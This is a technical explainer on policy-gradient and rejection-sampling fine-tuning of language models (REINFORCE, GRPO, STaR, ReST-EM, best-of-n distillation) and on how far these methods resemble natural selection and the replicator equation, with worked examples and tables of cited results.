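# Policy-gradient and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as selection on a model's own behavior

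## What happens in one round of reinforcement learning or rejection-sampling fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that give a system's behavior a numerical score and change the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Developers apply it to language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents, after the models have learned to write from large collections of text. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes it as a standard stage of post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into a usable product, and uses mathematics from evolutionary biology to track its effects. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler related method in which the developer samples many answers from the model, discards those that fail a test, and trains the model to reproduce the rest.

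Both procedures look like variation followed by selection. Most of the details that determine how closely they resemble it appear in one round of training.

### One prompt, eight answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy, including any reasoning. The *base model* is the model before the training in question begins.

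Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, ran experiments with a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The problem is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. Suppose a developer samples eight rollouts for this prompt. Three of them factor the expression into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), count 51 pairs for one factor and 67 for the other, and subtract one because (0, 0) is counted twice. A fourth skips the subtraction and gets 118. The other four go wrong early.

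A checker compares each final answer with 117 and gives a *reward*, here 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rollout that ended at 118 gets 0, the same as the worst of the eight. Clay and colleagues also built a reward for this problem that gives partial credit for any of five intermediate results, but the all-or-nothing check is the usual one for mathematics.

The developer then subtracts a *baseline*, usually the average reward on the same prompt, from each rollout's reward to get its *advantage*. If three of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the baseline is 0.375. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. This scoring is the *selection step* because it determines how much each rollout will count in training.

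### From scores to weights

What remains is the *gradient step*: a change to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities. The basic rule is REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the prompt, y is a rollout, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability of that rollout under the current policy. J is the expected reward, which the developer wants to raise. A is the advantage. Its sign determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. ∇ log π has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the rollout's log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. 𝔼 is an average over rollouts sampled from the policy itself, which the developer estimates from the eight sampled rollouts.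 The developer multiplies this estimate by a small learning rate and adds the product to the weights.

The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible rollouts of probability times reward. The gradient of this sum is the sum of each reward times the gradient of its rollout's probability π, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. The extra factor of π makes the sum an average over the model's rollouts, so we can estimate it from samples. The reward doesn't need a gradient, so a checker can be any program that returns a number. This is one reason the method suits tasks such as mathematics and code.

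Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. The probabilities of all rollouts must sum to one, so a constant reward contributes nothing on average. In *“Modern” RL for LMs*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Ivison (2025) lists high variance and sensitivity to the scale of the reward as the main faults of plain REINFORCE. If all eight rewards were between 7 and 9, the plain rule would push up the probability of all eight rollouts, including the poor ones, and it would take many more samples to even this out.

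Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the three correct rollouts. For a single small step, this is equivalent to REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for each correct rollout, 0 for the others, and no baseline. The wrong rollouts lose probability only because the correct ones gain it. Versions of this *filtered imitation*, such as STaR and best-of-n distillation, differ in what they filter.

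### How GRPO computes the advantage

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, trains a second network (the critic) to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, omits the critic and compares rollouts of the same prompt with one another. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

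$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With eight rollouts and a reward of 0 or 1, the formula gives these values:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
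| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight rollouts, a correct rollout counts about seven times as much when it is the only success as when it is one of seven. The baseline alone produces this ratio, because the rollout beats the group's average by 0.875 in the first case and by only 0.125 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, about 3 when one or seven of the eight rollouts are correct and 2 when four are, so it magnifies the advantages most when nearly all the rollouts agree. The division gives some prompts more weight than others, so GRPO does not strictly follow the gradient of the expected reward. Ivison also describes a leave-one-out method that skips the division and compares each rollout with the average of the other seven. For a group of eight, its advantages are exactly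 8/7 of the plain difference from the group average.

In the bottom row of the table, all eight rollouts earn the same reward, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however much the eight texts differ in other ways. *RePO* (2025) attributes such groups to tasks that are too easy or too hard, and to policies whose outputs have become too alike. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) also links gradient quality to the diversity of the group.

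Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the policy differs from the one that produced them. GRPO, like PPO, therefore clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. Many versions also penalize distance from a reference policy, although Ivison notes that developers now often drop this penalty. At the end of the round, the developer discards the rollouts, samples eight new ones from the changed policy, and starts again.

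### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance). Lewontin stressed that these principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, genetic or otherwise, or require organisms to compete for something scarce. For example, two bacterial strains growing in excess broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Anything that varies, reproduces and inherits may evolve, and Lewontin applied the principles to molecules, cells and whole populations.

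Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes this list of conditions as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, and reformulates it in two ways for different uses. The conditions still work well as a checklist for a training round, although they do not guarantee change, since noisy inheritance can offset the effect of fitness differences.

The variation condition for selection is easy to meet if each rollout counts as an individual. Eight rollouts sampled from one policy differ, and the policy can be treated as the population, with each possible answer's probability as its share of that population. If the individual is instead the set of weights, there is only one, so the condition fails.

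Differences in fitness correspond to differences in advantage, which has the same form as the fitness term in the replicator equation. Under that equation, a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average fitness. The process can still count as selection even though people wrote the checker, because Lewontin's second principle does not specify why some variants do better, and plant breeders select too. A more serious difficulty is that fitness in biology means reproductive success, whereas reward is only a score that someone intends to turn into success. A gradient step can raise the probability of a wrong rollout that closely resembles three right ones, as could plausibly happen with the rollout that ended at 118.

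Inheritance is the doubtful condition, because rollouts have no offspring. The text of a successful rollout disappears after the gradient step, and no line of descent connects it to any particular rollout in the next round. Only a change in the weights carries over, and all eight rollouts contributed to it, some positively and some negatively. But Lewontin required only a correlation between parents and offspring, and later rollouts do tend to resemble the ones that earned high rewards. Whether that counts as inheritance depends on how strictly one defines "parent". Biologists have the same problem. Thomas and Capp (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, point to tumors, microbial communities and prebiotic networks of molecules, which persist and keep their structure without clear reproduction or lineages. They propose "selection for function" as a way to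 describe such systems, and present it as a complement to Darwinian explanation.

### Selection accounts of learning

Psychologists debated the analogy between learning and natural selection long before language models existed. In 1960 Donald Campbell published a paper on "blind variation and selective retention" in creative thought and other ways of gaining knowledge. According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Campbell deliberately avoided basing the theory on Darwin, did not cite him, and drew on writers such as Alexander Bain, who had published before the *Origin of Species*. But in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, Campbell (1975) traced his interest to a book by W. R. Ashby that he read in 1952, which made plain the formal analogy between natural selection and trial-and-error learning. By 1975 he regarded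 variation, selection and retention as the only explanation of how any system comes to fit another.

Campbell wrote that a retention mechanism cannot separate the useful parts of what it receives from the noise and has to preserve both. This applies closely to REINFORCE. The basic rule assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so it gives a digression, or a mistake that the rollout later corrects, the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

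The behaviorist B. F. Skinner gave the idea its best-known name in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). He held that one kind of cause operates in the evolution of species, the behavior of individuals and the evolution of cultures, and described it as "found only in living things, or in machines made by living things". In his account of operant learning, consequences strengthen some of the acts an animal happens to produce, while others lapse.

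In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) wanted a definition that would cover genes, the immune system and operant learning without being so general that it was empty. They defined selection as replication, variation and interaction with an environment, repeatedly alternating so that the interaction determines which changes get passed on. Sampling and scoring alternate in this way, but replication raises the question about inheritance again. Hull and Glenn later acknowledged that operant learning was a harder case for the account than genes or antibodies. This is a problem for extending the account to reinforcement learning, which is closer to operant learning than to the other two.

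The extension is even more contestable because the model produces its own variants, whereas Campbell's variation was supposed to be blind, though he never defined the word precisely. Simonton measures the opposite, "sightedness", by multiplying a variant's initial probability, its eventual usefulness, and the creator's prior knowledge of that usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If sampling probability is used as the initial probability, a correct answer that the model gives three times in eight cannot score above 0.375, while one that it gives nearly every time could score close to 1. Variation in the same round can therefore be nearly blind on one prompt and highly sighted on another.

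The policy's probabilities also determine whether any samples succeed and can be selected. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the full string. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. At these rates, about a quarter of the first model's groups of eight samples would contain at least one success, compared with about one in 25 of the second model's.

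The other contestable feature is the gradient. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, defends Campbell's program but separates selection from instruction, in which the environment shapes a thing directly. For example, a locksmith can push a brass key blank into a lock and then file it wherever the lock has left marks. Cziko classes backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks, as instruction. A training round contains both processes. The checker works by selection, because it returns a score for a finished rollout and no hint of how to improve it. The gradient step then computes which way to move each of the model's weights to make the successful rollouts likelier. Natural selection has no equivalent of this step, because an organism's survival does not revise the genes it passes on. The same weights also serve every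 prompt, so eight attempts at one algebra problem can alter the model's answers to questions unrelated to algebra.

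## How do STaR, expert iteration and best-of-n distillation differ as filters?

STaR, expert iteration and best-of-n distillation all follow the pattern of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They differ in how they select the better candidates and in how much better those candidates are than the model's usual output. The size of that gap limits how much the model can learn from one round.

### From game search to answer checking

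Expert iteration began with board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of stones. They split the program into an *apprentice*, a neural network that proposes moves without looking ahead, and an *expert*, a tree search that tries out many continuations before it picks a move. One iteration has four steps:

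1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the developer collects positions from those games.
2. In each position the expert runs 10,000 simulated games and counts how often it explored each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice steers the next searches toward promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

Expert iteration filters single moves. The search spends more of its simulations on moves that tend to win, and an apprentice network learns to imitate the search. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the expert's most explored move and another to predict the share of simulations each move received. Both predicted the expert's move about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, so it would score roughly 57% against the other. Unlike the single most explored move, the shares show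 when two moves were almost equally good.

Search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against plain search, whereas plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the same opponent. Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE from the same starting network and became a stronger player. DeepMind independently developed the same scheme for its Go program, AlphaGo Zero.

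A reasoning problem in ordinary language has no rules of play to search through, but if the answer is known, a program can still check it. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took expert iteration as their inspiration and used an answer check in place of the search. They started from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and repeated this loop until accuracy stopped rising:

1. The developer shows the model a few worked examples, followed by a training question. The model writes one *rationale* (its reasoning) and an answer, taking the likeliest token at each step.
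2. The developer keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model missed, the developer adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and samples again. If the new rationale reaches the answer, the developer keeps it and deletes the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the question unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this *rationalization*.
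4. The developer fine-tunes the original model, not the latest one, on both sets of rationales. The resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

Rationalization changes which candidates the model generates but not the test they must pass. Without it, the loop eventually stalls, because a question the model never solves contributes nothing to training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning to give answers directly. STaR raised this to 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a directly fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rationalization barely helped (10.7% against 10.1%), and both scores are very low by current standards.

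The answer check can accept bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. On a question with five choices, a random guess passes about one time in five. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to get more candidates, they got more lucky answers and consistently worse models. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) found in preliminary experiments that rationalization also led to many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

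### Reusing the batch and repeating the round

STaR tests one rationale per question and accepts or rejects it. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) studies machine translation, where a learned reward model gives each translation a graded score, so the developer can choose how strict to be. In the Grow step, the developer samples many translations of each sentence and adds them to the original human data. In the Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the translations that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on what remains of the same batch. The developer may repeat this several times because sampling takes the most compute. In these experiments, the thresholds rose from 0.7 to as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

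On a German–English benchmark, the model began with an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training on the unfiltered samples raised it to 71.9, and four Improve steps on the same batch raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step and then three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Most of the gain therefore came from the filter and from sampling again with the improved model. PPO reached 71.6 with roughly as much data as one Grow step supplies.

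Singh and colleagues adapted the method to mathematics and programming as ReST-EM. The reward in these domains is pass or fail, so there is no threshold to raise. ReST-EM samples 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem and keeps at most ten correct ones for each. Like STaR, it starts each round of fine-tuning from the base model. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting samples by how well they succeed and refitting a model to the weighted samples.

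Three iterations with Google's PaLM 2-L model gave 41.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while one iteration with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeated mild selection slightly beat a single larger round. On the smaller programming dataset, a second iteration lowered the test score, probably because the model had overfitted to its 2,342 training problems. Restarting from the base model gave similar results on this training task to continuing from the previous iteration, but clearly better results on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark.

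### The link to REINFORCE

With a reward of 0 or 1, the equivalence between filtered imitation and REINFORCE follows from one line of algebra. For a prompt x, let p be the success rate, meaning the probability that a rollout from the current policy is correct. The REINFORCE gradient without a baseline is an average over all rollouts. Failures have a reward of 0 and drop out of it, while successes have a reward of 1 and make up a fraction p of the total:

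$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] \;=\; p\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;\big|\;r = 1\,\big]$$

The last factor is the gradient of filtered imitation on fresh samples, so on any single prompt REINFORCE moves the weights in the same direction as filtered imitation, with a step scaled by the success rate. Zelikman and colleagues also described STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient.

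The left-hand side is also the gradient of p, since the expected reward of a 0-or-1 test is the success rate. Dividing by p shows that filtered imitation follows the gradient of log p. REINFORCE maximizes the average success rate across prompts, while filtered imitation with equal weight on every prompt maximizes the average log success rate, so going from 1% to 2% on a hard problem counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on an easy one.

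### Where the methods part

Real training runs depart from the identity in several ways, including how they weight prompts. If the developer keeps every correct rollout and counts each equally, a prompt's influence is proportional to its success rate, as in REINFORCE. ReST-EM instead keeps at most ten solutions per problem. With 32 samples, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time would supply about 29 correct solutions, and one that it solves 10% of the time about three. The cap cuts the 29 to ten, so the easy problem counts about three times as much as the hard one instead of nine times. In STaR, which takes one near-deterministic answer per question, a question counts fully or not at all.

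Filtered imitation never trains on failures, while a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 lowers their probability only if it uses a baseline. The baseline doesn't change the average update, so failures add no new direction on average, but they can change how noisy the update is when a group has only a few rollouts.

Finally, the identity assumes that the samples come from the current model. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore compared their filtered loss to an online policy gradient only for the start of training, while the model still resembles the one that produced the samples. After many steps on the same batch, the model is fitting a fixed set of texts and may memorize them.

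Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much these differences matter. They trained two open models on about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling four rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts per iteration. Their filtered-imitation method, RAFT, is rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which each iteration continues training the current model. To correct for stale samples, RAFT++ also weights each token by the ratio of its new to its old probability and, like GRPO, limits that ratio. The scores below are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers to each question.

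| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Correcting for stale samples closed 3.8 points of the 4-point gap between filtered imitation and GRPO on the Qwen model, and 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gap on LLaMA. In these runs, most of the disadvantage of filtered imitation came from reusing samples without this correction. The correction needs both the token weighting and the limit, since weighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

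Reinforce, which uses failures, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Xiong and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which has the same effect as a fixed baseline of one half on a 0-or-1 reward. When all four rollouts fail, this rule lowers the probability of all four texts and raises none. These updates would cancel over a very large number of samples, but over four they are mostly noise. GRPO gives such a group an advantage of zero. Removing the all-wrong groups from Reinforce produced most of GRPO's improvement over it, and dividing by the standard deviation added little.

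Training on failures seems to matter more later in a run. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations as its outputs became less varied, and eventually fell behind. For programming tasks, *ReST-RL* (2025) uses reward-based filtering to choose partial solutions, then samples new continuations from them and trains with GRPO. It did better than plain GRPO on several coding benchmarks.

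### How strongly best-of-n selects

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n rollouts, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer can give that rollout to a user as the answer, which takes n times the compute, or use it as training data, as Meta did when fine-tuning Llama 2. Because the method uses only ranks, we can calculate its selection strength exactly under simple assumptions.

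One measure of selection strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the winners and the original policy: the average, over winning rollouts, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Suppose that the reward is continuous, so there are no ties, and let u be the fraction of the policy's rollouts that a given rollout beats. For an ordinary rollout, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A rollout wins only if the other n − 1 all rank below it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the winners, for whom log u averages −1/n:

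$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The multiplier also shows that best-of-n never makes a rollout more than n times as likely as before.

The other measure is the gain in reward. If rewards for a prompt are normally distributed, the expected gain in standard deviations is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The table compares this with *truncation selection*, in which an animal breeder ranks a herd and breeds only from the top fraction.

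| n | KL divergence, best-of-n (nats) | Chance that the winner beats a new sample | Gain, best-of-n (SD) | Gain, top 1/n of a large herd (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.97 |

Returns diminish quickly as n grows, and quadrupling the samples from 4 to 16 adds only 0.74 standard deviations to the gain. The breeder gains more than best-of-n at every n because truncation compares all the animals at once. Choosing the best of each group of four keeps the winner of a poor group and discards the second-best of a strong group, even when the second-best is the better animal.

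But the breeder also changes the population more. Keeping the top quarter has a divergence of log 4, about 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4. For a normally distributed reward, the largest possible gain at a divergence of D nats is √(2D) standard deviations. Best-of-4 achieves 91% of the limit for its divergence, and keeping the top quarter achieves 76%. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier experiments found that gains grow with the square root of the divergence for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Developers prefer small divergences because a model that stays close to the original tends to keep its other abilities.

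Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the policy rarely produces the same text twice. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), because the better output can at most double in probability.

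Pass/fail rewards put a similar ceiling on the divergence. Keeping only correct rollouts multiplies the probability of each by 1/p, where p is the model's success rate on the problem, so the divergence is log(1/p). This is zero for a problem the model always solves, 0.98 nats for one it solves three times in eight, and 4.6 nats for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, provided that the developer samples enough to find a success. A correctness filter therefore applies the most selection pressure to the hardest problems the model can still solve, whereas best-of-n with a graded reward applies nearly the same pressure to every prompt.

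### Training one sample to match the best of n

Best-of-n distillation trains a model to produce in one sample the kind of output that best-of-n would select from several. The simplest version trains the model to imitate only the winning samples, and it has done poorly. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used it to train GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and could not get a good trade-off between reward and divergence from the original model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, found on a summarization task that imitation alone did worse than methods that also used a policy gradient.

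Their explanation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation minimizes the *forward* KL, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to any winner, so the model may spread its probability too widely. The *backward* KL averages over the model's own rollouts and penalizes those that would rarely win. Sessa and colleagues showed that its gradient is a policy gradient whose reward is essentially log u, the logarithm of a rollout's percentile rank among the original model's outputs, with a penalty for moving away from that model. The developer can estimate u by scoring a few rollouts from the original model. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so the training mostly teaches the model to avoid bad outputs.

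The three distillation methods of 2024 use different training objectives. Variational best-of-n, by Amini and colleagues, minimizes the backward KL with PPO. BOND uses a mix of forward and backward KL. BoNBoN, from *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), trains the model to imitate the best response and adds a loss that compares the best response with the worst. Gui and colleagues also showed that the best-of-n distribution is essentially what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce from a suitably rescaled reward.

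Even good distillation usually recovers only part of the gain, and the standard explanation in animal breeding is the *breeder's equation*. The improvement in the offspring equals the parents' advantage multiplied by the heritability, the fraction of the variation in a trait that parents reliably transmit. Parents from the top quarter of a herd are on average 1.27 standard deviations above the herd's mean. If the heritability is 0.3, their offspring will average only 0.38 above it, because most of the parents' advantage came from things like good feed and luck.

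Part of a winning rollout's advantage is also luck. Suppose a model guesses an obscure date correctly one time in four. Best-of-4 with a reliable checker will find the right date 68% of the time, but imitating winners on other questions does not teach the model this date, and a single sample will still be right about a quarter of the time on new questions of this kind. A habit such as checking the arithmetic can carry over to new prompts if it is common among the winners. Best-of-n also has an advantage over any single sample because it chooses among n complete texts, while the distilled model has to commit to each token as it writes. When the scorer is a learned reward model, some winners are texts that it overrated, and a model that imitates the winners more closely learns more of that error.

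Best-of-n distillation can be strengthened by repeating it, just as breeders overcome low heritability by selecting over many generations. The best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy has the same distribution as the best of four from the original, so four rounds of perfect distillation would match best-of-16 with only two samples per prompt in each round. Sessa and colleagues did this by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. The reward kept rising, whereas with distillation toward a fixed n it leveled off, sooner for smaller n. Google used a version of the method to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

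Gulcehre and colleagues had seen something similar with ReST. Their best model needed fewer than 10 samples to match the reward that the original supervised model reached with 200. Yet sampling several answers and keeping the best still raised the ReST model's reward, so training had not captured all the gain from selection. Singh and colleagues similarly warn that ReST-EM, which considerably improved the accuracy of single answers, may not close the gap to pass@k when k is large. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

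## Does a policy-gradient update follow the equation for natural selection?

Reinforcement learning makes rollouts with above-average rewards more probable, much as natural selection makes types with above-average fitness more common. But the ordinary policy gradient does not follow the standard equation for natural selection. It changes probabilities at different rates, favoring rollouts that are already common more than the equation does. A corrected version, the *natural policy gradient*, matches the equation exactly if the model is a simple table of probabilities, and approximately if it is a neural network.

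### The replicator equation

Suppose that a prompt has a finite set of possible answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call *actions*. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, r(a) its reward, and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. The replicator equation is

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\big[\,r(a) - \bar r\,\big], \qquad \bar r = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$$

Biologists read π(a) as the share of a large population that is type a, and r(a) as that type's fitness. The term in brackets is the advantage. The factor π(a) in front reflects reproduction. If two types both grow by 10%, one with 300 members gains 30 and one with 100 gains 10. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) points out that the equation can also describe a single player whose probability of choosing each action changes with experience.

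In the games that they survey, an action's reward usually depends on what the other players do. A checker that scores answers to a fixed problem gives each answer a constant reward, and the equation then has a simple solution:

$$\pi_t(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{t\,r(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{t\,r(b)}}$$

The solution multiplies each initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. This *exponential reweighting* is also the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for making repeated decisions. Over a short time η, the rescaled multiplier is close to 1 + η[r(a) − r̄], which is the replicator equation in discrete steps.

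Two actions with equal rewards have the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so the equation cannot create new types, as Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) note in *Conjugate Natural Selection*.

The filters used in STaR and best-of-n distillation also fit this solution. Keeping only the correct rollouts gives the distribution that the replicator equation approaches in the long run with a reward of 0 or 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a rollout at percentile rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is exponential reweighting for a time of n − 1 with log u as the reward. Training a model to match the filtered rollouts perfectly would therefore apply the replicator equation for a fixed length of time.

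### The extra factor in the ordinary gradient

A language model does not store probabilities directly. It computes a number called a *logit* for each option, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z(a)}}{\sum_b e^{z(b)}}$$

The simplest case is a *tabular* policy, in which every action has its own logit z(a) that training can change independently of the others. Raising z(a) slightly changes π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and changes the probability of every other action b at the rate −π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by its reward and adding them up gives the gradient of the expected reward J:

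$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(a)} = \pi(a)\,r(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b) = \pi(a)\,\big[\,r(a)-\bar r\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but here it gives the change in a logit instead of a probability. Converting changes in logits to changes in probabilities multiplies by π(a) again. To reproduce the replicator equation, each logit would have to change by the advantage alone.

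The policy gradient in effect counts an action's frequency twice. When the logits of a common action and a rare one rise by the same amount, the softmax gives the common action a larger gain in probability. The model also samples the common action more often, and each successful sample raises that action's logit.

### Three actions worked through

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem by substitution 10% of the time and by factoring 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. Both methods earn a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4.

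| | Substitution | Factoring | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Advantage | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Probability × advantage | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.24 |
| After filtering and a perfect fit | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After exponential reweighting, step size 1 | 0.161 | 0.483 | 0.356 |
| After one ordinary gradient step, learning rate 1 | 0.113 | 0.383 | 0.504 |

Filtering and exponential reweighting both keep the ratio of substitution to factoring at 1 to 3. The ordinary gradient adds 0.06 to the logit for substitution and 0.18 to the logit for factoring, so after one step the ratio is 1 to 3.38, even though the checker scored both methods the same.

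The lead keeps growing as training continues. The next table compares the two rules at equal success rates, assuming very small steps and no sampling error.

| Success rate | Replicator: substitution | Replicator: factoring | Ordinary gradient: substitution | Ordinary gradient: factoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% | 80% |
| 99% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 4% | 95% |
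| Approaching 100% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Under the ordinary gradient, substitution rises to about 12.5% while the wrong answers are still becoming less common, then falls. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that this gradient always eliminates actions with less than the highest reward, and that when two actions share the highest reward, the more common one keeps extending its lead. They did not establish whether the less common one is eventually eliminated too.

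It does in this example, for a reason that applies generally. The logit changes sum to zero at every step (0.06 + 0.18 − 0.24), so as the logit for the wrong answer falls without limit, the sum of the other two rises without limit. Barzdukas and colleagues also showed that the difference between e⁻ᶻ for the two correct methods stays constant, which puts a ceiling on the logit for substitution. Only the logit for factoring can therefore rise without limit.

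The ordinary gradient can also initially favor a worse action over a better one. Suppose that substitution still earns 1 but factoring earns only 0.8. The replicator equation would always move the ratio toward substitution, the better method. The ordinary gradient initially changes the logits by 0.066 for substitution and 0.138 for factoring, so the ratio first moves toward factoring. With exact gradients, substitution still dominates eventually, but training may stop before then. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls this kind of dependence on initial probabilities "rich-get-richer" and simulates it with and without sampling noise.

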